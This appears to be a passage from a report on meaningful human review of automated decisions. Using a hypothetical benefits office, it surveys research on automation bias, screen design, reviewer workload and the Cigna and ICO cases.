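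### What reviewers add in practice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

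The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues cite other researchers who ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so the AI did better without them. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

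Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using almost none of the same studies. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with the researchers checking a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the finding is close to the earlier one, which covered older technology. Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so the benefits office can't use either average to predict how its own caseworkers will do.

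*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers more encouraging evidence from a real workplace, a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the riskiest cases as mandatory investigations, which they could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores, creating an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose.

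The workers noticed some of the errors, particularly when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The agency provided services to the family in more than half of the understated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers did less well with the mandatory cases. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those that it marked by mistake, which is not a large difference. These percentages aren't quite a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because a worker may have good reasons to decline a high-risk case or investigate a lower-risk one. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so there was often little to notice.

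According to the study, the workers succeeded partly because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. When the tool miscounted a family's previous contacts with the agency, the correct history was still in the records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study does not establish whether later recruits would do as well.

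Most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but it didn't help them. Angelova and colleagues compared the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm with the rest. These judges overrode it about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so an employer couldn't have identified them by counting overrides. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also tended to overreact to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, but it indicates that an office should choose reviewers for how they use extra information,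 not just for having it.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The history improved the diagnoses. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

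The radiologists did pay attention to the AI, but they gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because she sees a faint shadow, and the AI predicts pneumonia based on the same shadow. If she treats the prediction as independent, she counts one piece of evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model this mistake mathematically and find that the overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows helps determine whether combining the two is an improvement. This is a reason to give the caseworker facts the model didn't have instead of a second look at the same payslip.

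### When the model is better than the reviewer

In their human-computer interaction (HCI) paper *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) argue that a system expected to outperform people must always count as solely automated. They reason that if the system is better than the reviewer, any routine disagreement with it would be "at best arbitrary and at worst, harmful", so the reviewer can't contribute meaningfully. If they are right, buying a better model could be enough to make the benefits office's human decisions count as solely automated.

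The meta-analyses and the bail study support part of this argument, since people who overrule a better system often make things worse. But a system can be better on average and still be worse in the cases where someone disagrees with it. The break-even condition doesn't include the reviewers' unaided accuracy. A caseworker who would get 15% of these applications wrong on her own could still improve on a model that gets 10% wrong, if she makes her mistakes on different applications.

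In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true or false, while seeing the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gave of each being true. Participants got 73.5% right, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. The AI outperformed people working without it, who would have scored an estimated 67.3%. But when it rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, participants were right 62% of the time. The researchers predicted that letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and leaving the rest to people, would raise accuracy to 75.1%. They then tested this and four other arrangements on new participants, and all five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

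People who were worse than the AI therefore still improved the results, which contradicts the "always" in Veale and colleagues' claim. The improvement was small, though, and it may not last. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Veale and colleagues' view of what people can contribute may become more accurate as models improve at tasks like this one.

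When reviewers check facts from public sources, they know little that a better model could not also find. A benefits caseworker, however, may learn on the phone that an employer issued a wrong payslip and has since corrected it. Without that information, even a model that is superb at reading payslips could get the case wrong, however accurate it becomes in general. Disagreeing with the model for that reason is neither arbitrary nor harmful.

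But people may stop using such facts once they see the model's answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports another experiment with radiologists, chest X-rays and clinical histories. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had most to offer. When the radiologists saw AI predictions, the combined judgments moved further from the benchmark in those same cases. Some reduction in the history's influence is rational, because a good prediction from the image leaves less for the history to add. But the reduction was about 2.6 times what that would justify, and it affected all but the most skilled radiologists. They kept working, but engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. The benefits office therefore can't assume that a caseworker who knows about the corrected payslip will give it proper weight.

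The claim is also legally doubtful. Courts and regulators require the reviewer to weigh the case and be able to change the result, but not to be more accurate than the model. In practice, though, an office that knows its caseworkers' overrides do harm will want fewer of them. If it discourages them enough, confirmation becomes automatic and the decisions really are solely automated. Veale and colleagues themselves see their argument as a reason to design systems whose results people can improve. They add that if the human review of a contested decision isn't meaningful either, the person affected can contest its result too.

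### Treating the applicant as an individual

Some people want a human to decide for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them.

A machine-learning model can't decide in this way because it works by generalising from past cases. More data would not solve the problem. If the office added a field for late wages, the model would learn how applications with late wages usually turned out, and would treat the woman who was £10 over the limit as one of them. Binns's argument therefore differs from the one about private information, which no longer applies if somebody enters the missing fact into the system. Experiments on accuracy can't refute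 his argument, because even a model that never made a mistake about eligibility would not have considered her case on its own merits.

But a human reviewer doesn't guarantee individual justice. People generalise too, and a judge who detains a defendant because of an out-of-state address treats him as a member of a type. Binns's argument therefore implies that a person is necessary, but not that any particular caseworker will treat people as individuals. The argument is also stronger where the law leaves room for judgment. If the income limit has no exceptions, a caseworker who makes one is breaking the rules, and the proper remedy is to change the rules.

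Binns raises two difficulties of his own. One is how to reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination. Two women might each be £10 over the limit for the same reason, but only one might get the benefit, because her caseworker was more sympathetic. The other is that applying human judgment unevenly can itself be unfair. If the office reviews only the refusals in which the model has low confidence, a woman whose file looks ordinary never gets a person's attention, even if she has an exceptional reason for being over the limit. An office that takes individual justice seriously would have to let applicants ask for a caseworker, whatever the model's confidence, and give the caseworker time to listen.

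### Answering for the decision

An applicant may also want somebody to explain a refusal and take responsibility if it was wrong. This is a reason to have a named person even if she never improves a decision. Evidence from bail courts suggests that having to answer for decisions may not make people better at them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Elections are a crude check on individual decisions, so a supervisor who asks caseworkers to explain particular cases might have more effect.

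An algorithm's advice may also change how much blame a person expects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge who releases somebody on the algorithm's advice may expect less criticism if the defendant is arrested again.

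If caseworkers think the same way, requiring a signature won't make them feel fully responsible for a refusal that the model proposed, and they shouldn't be held fully responsible for it. A caseworker can answer for whether she read the file and how she judged it. The more senior person who decided to use a model that gets one refusal in ten wrong should answer for that decision, and shouldn't use the caseworker's signature to avoid blame.

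### Choosing how much to review

The office can now compare its options. Suppose the original model also gives a confidence level for each refusal, and the 200 least certain refusals include 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose too that if applicants had to appeal to get a review, 40 of those wrongly refused and 60 of those rightly refused would do so. If reviewers have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate under each option, the results are as follows.

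| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants created | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Review of the 200 least certain refusals | 200 | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Appeal only | 100 | 76 | 3 | 79 |

Full review leaves the fewest people wrongly without a benefit, but it creates by far the most wrong grants. It is the best of the four if a wrong refusal is more than 3.25 times as bad as a wrong grant. It is also the natural choice where the office wants a person to consider every applicant individually, or where the law forbids automating refusals. But at ten minutes a file, caseworkers would spend about 167 hours a month to reduce the number of errors by 15.

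Reviewing selected cases takes about 33 hours and reduces the number of errors by 42. The improvement comes from applying the break-even condition to each group separately. Among the 200 uncertain refusals, 40% are wrong, so review is well worthwhile. Among the other 800, only 2.5% are wrong, and the same caseworkers would correct 12 refusals and wrongly overturn 39. The X-ray experiment also supports using review selectively, since Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist using the AI. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also argued in an editorial for clearly separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), but Rajpurkar is one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, so this isn't independent support. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided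 up the work, but they warn that this comparison can't establish cause.

Selective review depends on the model being uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. If its confidence levels are unreliable, wrong refusals will be scattered among the 800 that nobody reads. Those 800 would also count as solely automated decisions, so the office would need a legal basis for them and would have to provide the safeguards. The office could also select files for review on grounds other than uncertainty. An applicant who faces eviction has more to lose from a wrong refusal, which raises w and justifies sending her file to a caseworker even when the model is confident.

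The appeal-only arrangement makes fewer errors in total than full review, because applicants who know that they qualify are more likely to appeal, so the appeals officer sees a high proportion of wrong refusals. Her hit rate may also be higher than the table assumes, since applicants can send her documents that the model never had. But in this example 60 of the 100 people wrongly refused never appeal, and those who do appeal wait without money. If a wrong refusal is even 1.2 times as bad as a wrong grant, full review is better. The office could still offer appeals alongside any other arrangement.

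The remaining choice is to have no system and let caseworkers decide alone. The office would need to know how many mistakes they would make on the same 1,000 applications without the model. If they made 70, they would do better than the model with full review but worse than the model with selective review. In both meta-analyses, people did better on average with AI than without it, so keeping some kind of system will often be more accurate. Having none makes more sense where the decision depends mainly on facts that emerge only in conversation, or on discretion that the law gives to a person. In those cases a caseworker would have to do nearly all the work herself, and the model's proposal might only distract her.

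## Designing what the reviewer sees, and when

Once the benefits office has chosen which refusals its caseworkers will read, someone has to design the screen they will use. Currently, a caseworker sees one line, "Proposed: refuse. Income above limit. Confidence 94%", above a large "Confirm" button, and she has to open another program to find the payslips. Almost everything about this screen could be different, from the evidence next to the proposal to the number of clicks it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices and only recommended others. Most of the tests used medical images or short puzzles, so they can suggest in which direction a design influences people's decisions, but not how many wrong refusals a caseworker would catch.

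### The evidence next to the output

A caseworker is unlikely to catch an error unless she looks at the document that reveals it, and what a system displays affects where people look. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms, then to read the same images six weeks later with an AI product that marks suspicious regions. The AI missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers detected a median of 71% of these without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on points in those images slightly less often when they used the AI. They had seen every image before, which if anything should have made the second reading easier. They seem to have searched less carefully when the AI had found nothing.

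False marks did not cause the same harm. The AI wrongly flagged 14 mammograms of women without cancer, and the readers gave the all-clear in 39% of these cases with AI and 21% without it. Marks can also help without adding much reading time. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and there was no evidence that their reading time changed.

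The office's screen should therefore show the payslip itself, with the line the model read highlighted. It should also list the documents the model did not use. Otherwise a caseworker who sees one highlighted line may stop there and miss the employer's letter explaining a back payment. The list is a precaution inferred from the missed cancers, and Taib and colleagues did not test anything like it. If finding the payslips in another program takes a minute, putting everything on one screen should save the office nearly 17 hours over 1,000 refusals.

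### Judging before seeing the output

A displayed answer can also change how people interpret the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

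These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The system was also simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

An obvious remedy is to make people reach their own view first. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's automatic acceptance of an answer so that they have to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI helped them and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

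Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Of the three forcing designs, one showed the suggestion only if the participant clicked a button, one only after a 30-second wait, and one only after the participant had given a first answer, which they could revise. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. Participants without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

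Over all the meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% with the ordinary designs. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. The smaller increase suggests that participants also rejected more of the good suggestions, although the estimates are too rough to be sure. If they did, this would matter a great deal in the benefits office, where a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate cancels out a nine-point rise in the hit rate.

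Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best, and people who enjoy demanding mental work gained the most from them. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment supports forcing in general but does not show that judging first works by itself.

### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) directly tested having people judge a case before seeing the AI's output. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw a visual trace of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI system also labelled every sound, and the instructions described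 it as 96% accurate in validation.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's label before hearing the sound. The other group listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the label and could listen again and change their answer. The researchers had secretly edited the labels to simulate a failing system. The AI got nine of the first ten sounds right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

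In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right only 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this was also how often they rejected the AI's wrong labels. The group that judged before seeing the AI's label corrected 52% of the wrong labels, while the group that saw the label first corrected 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

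This is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. Individual scores varied so widely that the gap between the groups in the last block was about 1.75 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But the experiment gives no sign that judging first helped.

In the group that judged before seeing the AI's label, first answers did not become detectably less accurate from block to block, even when the sounds and traces no longer matched. From the second block on, these answers were also more accurate than those participants gave with the AI's help. In the last block, some people must therefore have reached the right answer, seen a wrong label and changed their minds.

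Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

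Changing one's answer may have been reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. When they disagree, she should conclude that there is about an 86% chance the AI is right, so she has good reason to defer to it. If the AI has deteriorated and is right only half the time, that chance is 20%. Judging first gives her an opinion of her own, but she will still have reason to abandon it if she believes the advertised 96%.

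The number of disagreements should have warned her. With the same doctor, they would rise from about three in ten sounds in the first block to eight in ten in the last. The screen showed no count of them, and people who had judged first were no more likely to notice the decline than the others. A computer could easily keep this count and alert the doctor, or somebody responsible for the system, when it rises.

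### Why the experiments may disagree

Buçinca and colleagues compared designs that all gave people something to check. A participant who disagreed with the AI could look at the photograph again and see the bread the AI had missed. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI gave only a label, and a faint murmur is much harder to confirm than bread in a photograph. If people catch errors by checking, judging before they see the AI's answer can help only when they have something to check.

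One experiment also used members of the public and an AI that was wrong at a steady rate, while the other used people with medical training and an AI that deteriorated quickly. The heart-sound experiment always presented the blocks in the same order and left out the patient's other symptoms, which might have given a doctor better grounds for resisting the AI's advice. No single difference explains the conflict, but other studies also cast doubt on judging first as a remedy.

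AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When readers saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered rating in 36% of cases. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to match the altered one in 34%. The two measures differ slightly, but readers who judged first were still misled by altered ratings. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared participants' radiography diagnoses before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

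*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The 373 participants decided whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, a task closer to the benefits office's because it involves judging a person's file.

Judging first takes more of the reviewer's time, because she does the work herself and then has to reconsider it. Schlicker and colleagues expect it to lengthen diagnosis, though they did not measure by how much. If it added two minutes to each file, the office would need another 33 hours a month to review all 1,000 refusals, or about 7 hours to review the 200 least certain. Judging first may still be worthwhile, partly because caseworkers who keep making their own judgments may keep the ability to do so.

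### Advice from language models

Language models can give advice by discussing the case instead of assigning a label, which changes how disagreements are presented. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised GPT-4 system with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and differed, with comments. In one version the clinician saw the AI's opinion first, and in the other the clinician went first.

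Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% when clinicians used conventional resources. As in the heart-sound experiment, judging first showed no advantage. The synthesis may have helped by turning a disagreement into specific points to examine, but both versions included it, so Everett and colleagues' comparison cannot show how much it contributed. An average over all cases also shows little about what happens when the AI is wrong.

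In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), doctors classified deposits in the arteries of the neck from written scan reports, with and without a language model. With help from DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings were right without AI and wrong with it. These new mistakes typically came from ambiguous reports, where the doctor had no clear fact to check a plausible answer against.

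The evidence on benefits staff is limited, but it suggests the same conclusion. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial of chatbots for caseworkers. When the chatbots were accurate, they could help staff answer factual questions.

### A label, a score or a range

A label such as "refuse" looks the same whether the applicant is £5 or £500 over the limit. It can also lead to very different decisions in cases with almost the same score, as the bail recommendations did. A score shows that a case is close, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten proposals made with 90% confidence are correct.

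According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, but the mammography study did not test this. Buçinca and colleagues tested something similar in one of their two ordinary designs, which told participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. This made no significant difference. General warnings may not work either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, cites evidence that clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even when they knew the system was unreliable.

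The office could at least replace "Confidence 94%" with an error rate that a caseworker can use. If checks of past cases bore out the rates in the earlier example, the screen could show that about 4 in 10 refusals like this one turn out to be wrong if the case is among the 200 least certain, or about 1 in 40 if it isn't. The office would have to keep these figures up to date, since the heart-sound experiment shows what can happen when people rely on an outdated one.

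When the model estimates a quantity, the screen could show a range. From "Income £1,140 to £1,310, limit £1,200", the caseworker can see that the applicant may be on either side of the limit and that she needs to establish the exact income. The argument for ranges is based on reasoning, not on any of these experiments. Reading either display takes a few seconds.

For the least certain cases, the office could also withhold the proposal altogether. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, uncertain predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse, so a caseworker might do better with the file alone.

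### Whether to show reasons

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad advice by revealing bad reasoning, but they can also make the advice more convincing even when nobody examines them. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) showed 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, short descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant for each. Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with a simulated model's recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time.

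Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and clinicians scored the rating of the drug they chose. They averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.384 with correct advice, which was not a significant improvement. With wrong advice, they averaged 0.299. The score depended partly on the explanation that came with the wrong advice:

| Explanation shown with wrong advice | Average score |
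|---|---|
| Four facts from the patient's history that influenced the model | 0.262 |
| None | 0.298 |
| An empty statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Relevant prescribing rules, such as sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.327 |

Only the list of four facts produced a score significantly below the 0.357 clinicians scored without advice. The differences between the four explanations are less certain, because their margins of error overlap. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list was easy to take in but contained too little information. Clinicians felt about as confident with wrong advice as with none, so a survey of their confidence would not have revealed the problem.

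The study that AuntMinnieEurope describes had a more encouraging result. When the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, the share of altered ratings that misled the radiologists fell by half, from 36% to 18% when the AI gave its rating first and from 34% to 17% when the radiologists did. But the study had only six radiologists, and they saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

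Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but with a list of facts about a patient, the psychiatrist still has to work out whether those facts justify the drug.

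If the screen explains a proposed refusal with "main factors: income, household size, length of employment", the caseworker still doesn't know what to check. With "Monthly income £1,450, from the total on the April payslip", she can go to the payslip and see within seconds that the total includes a one-off payment, whereas working out eligibility from scratch might take ten minutes. The screen should show the reason that produced the proposal, because a plausible one written afterwards could send her to the wrong document.

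### The effort of agreeing

On the office's current screen, confirming a refusal takes one click, while disagreeing opens a form that requires a written justification. A caseworker who is unsure therefore has a reason to agree. The screen is easier to change than her workload or the penalties for disagreeing, though those may matter more.

The case for making it as easy to disagree as to agree rests mostly on logic. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County also found it harder to disagree, but nobody can tell how many more of the mistaken investigations they would have declined if both had taken the same effort.

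Either way, the office could ask caseworkers which document supports the decision. Choosing a document is quicker than writing an explanation and harder to do without opening the file. At 20 seconds a case, choosing documents for 1,000 refusals would take between five and six hours. Caseworkers in a hurry could still choose the payslip every time, so the office would need to check the answers occasionally.

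Reviewers should also have a way to say that the file does not settle the matter, such as a "Cannot tell yet" button. Having AI advice available may discourage them from using it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect. Putting money at stake made people more willing to withhold judgment, but by about the same amount with and without AI advice, so the effect remained. If reviewers rarely use the button, the office shouldn't take that as evidence that the files are clear.

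### What overseers ask for

Most of these experiments measured whether people caught errors. Faas and colleagues instead asked the twelve people in their 2025 workshops what would have helped them oversee the AI that marked student answers. The researchers identified four needs among the participants: understanding their own role, understanding the AI's abilities and reasoning, contributing something meaningful, and having contact with other people or the AI.

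The most surprising designs came from participants' need to understand their role. They had marked exams before, and the layout made them slip back into marking. Two groups therefore removed the choice to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the whole task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so they could focus on the ones that mattered, such as those of students who had narrowly failed.

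The benefits office can't copy all of this. Removing the decision on each case makes sense for someone monitoring a stream of outputs, but the caseworker must confirm each refusal. She could still use a queue that puts the least certain refusals first. A sentence telling her to find out whether the refusal is wrong would also help, as would learning later which of her corrections were right. Some participants wanted to discuss answers with a human-like AI colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias and overreliance.

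A small number of students and researchers made these requests, and nobody tested whether the resulting designs helped reviewers catch more errors. The forcing experiment found that people may prefer a screen that works badly for them, so the requests are a better guide to making the work bearable than to making it accurate.

### One refusal, before and after

Suppose an applicant's April payslip shows £1,450, including a one-off back payment of £300. Her regular income is £1,150 and the limit is £1,200, so she qualifies. The present screen shows a proposed refusal with 94% confidence, and a caseworker who doesn't open the other program will probably confirm it.

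The redesigned screen opens with the payslip and asks for the applicant's regular monthly income. The caseworker enters £1,150 and only then sees the proposal to refuse, the model's figure of £1,450, the highlighted total it came from, and the £300 difference. She looks at the payslip again, finds the back payment, and grants the benefit.

Asking for one figure instead of a complete decision is meant to avoid the problem in the heart-sound experiment, where a disagreement showed only that one of two opinions was wrong. A disagreement over a figure gives the caseworker a specific difference to trace, in this case £300. None of the experiments described above tested this version of judging first, and some of the other changes have little more evidence behind them.

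| Part of the screen | Before | After | What supports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Payslips in another program | Payslip alongside, with a list of documents the model did not use | Reasoning, with indirect support from Taib and colleagues |
| Order | Proposal first | Caseworker enters the income first | Reasoning; experiments on judging first conflict |
| Uncertainty | "Confidence 94%" | Share of similar refusals that proved wrong | Reasoning; a confidence message made no significant difference for Buçinca and colleagues |
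| Reasons | "Income above limit" | The figure used and the line it came from | Evidence that explanations help when checking is easy, though not from benefits cases |
| Response | One click to confirm, a form to disagree | "Refuse", "Grant" and "Cannot tell yet", each with a supporting document | Reasoning |

The change to the reasons has the best support and takes the caseworker almost no time. The question about income is the most speculative change and probably the slowest, so the office could start by using it only for the 200 least certain refusals. If it took a minute a case, it would add a little over three hours a month.

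## Giving reviewers authority, time and reasons to disagree

On the redesigned screen, the caseworker can see within seconds that a £300 back payment pushed the applicant over the limit. Whether she acts on it depends on the terms of her job. If her manager counts the files she closes, asks her to defend every grant and never looks at the refusals she confirms, she has good reason to confirm this one too. An organisation can unintentionally make a well-designed review ineffective in this way, even though her job description still gives her the authority the law requires.

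### How much time a case gets

Reviewing 1,000 refusals a month at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If a large local employer closes and applications triple, but the office hires nobody, reviewers have to cover 3,000 refusals in the same time, which leaves three minutes and twenty seconds for each.

The average understates the effect on files that contain errors. Suppose a file with nothing wrong takes eight minutes and a file with an error takes 28, because the caseworker has to ring the employer and redo the calculation. With 900 correct files and 100 with errors, the average is ten minutes. After the increase, a single 28-minute enquiry uses up the time allotted to more than eight files. The caseworker can still confirm a refusal quickly, but can disagree with one only by taking time from other applicants. When time runs short, caseworkers are therefore likely to stop making corrections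 first.

Reviewing all 3,000 files properly would take 500 hours and require roughly two more full-time caseworkers. The office could instead review only the 600 least certain refusals. If these include 240 of the 300 wrong ones, as in the earlier example, reviewing them would take about 160 hours, which the existing staff could just manage. (At an average of ten minutes a file, it would take 100 hours, but more of the uncertain files are slow to review.) The office would then have to admit that it automates the other 2,400 refusals, and provide the legal safeguards for them. Giving every file a brief review is tempting because the office can keep saying that a person checks every refusal.

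The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of reviewers spending very little time on each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong), published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica in March 2023, describes a system called PxDx. It flagged claims whose diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the treatment, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal records that the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

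The allegation was that doctors rejected claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the tool, PxDx, matches billing codes without using AI, runs after patients have been treated, and speeds up payment to doctors. If so, PxDx is not a machine-learning system, but Cigna's response does not explain what a doctor could weigh in just over a second. Patients sued in California that July, though a lawsuit alone does not establish what the doctors did.

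### Rejections that get only a glance

Reviewers can also run out of time for some people and not for others. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the British data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to over 30 employers about the software they use to score job applicants. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although most thought they were only using the tools to support human decisions.

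In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button each time. A single hiring round can therefore include both human decisions about successful candidates and automated rejections.

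The manager's training was correct, and more of it would probably not have helped. The ICO's *Key findings* gives another example, a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 1,667 hours, close to a year's work for one person, and nearly all of that time would be spent on applicants the company will reject. The ICO found that efficiency and real involvement conflicted most when volumes were high, and that employers could not consistently show how they then kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

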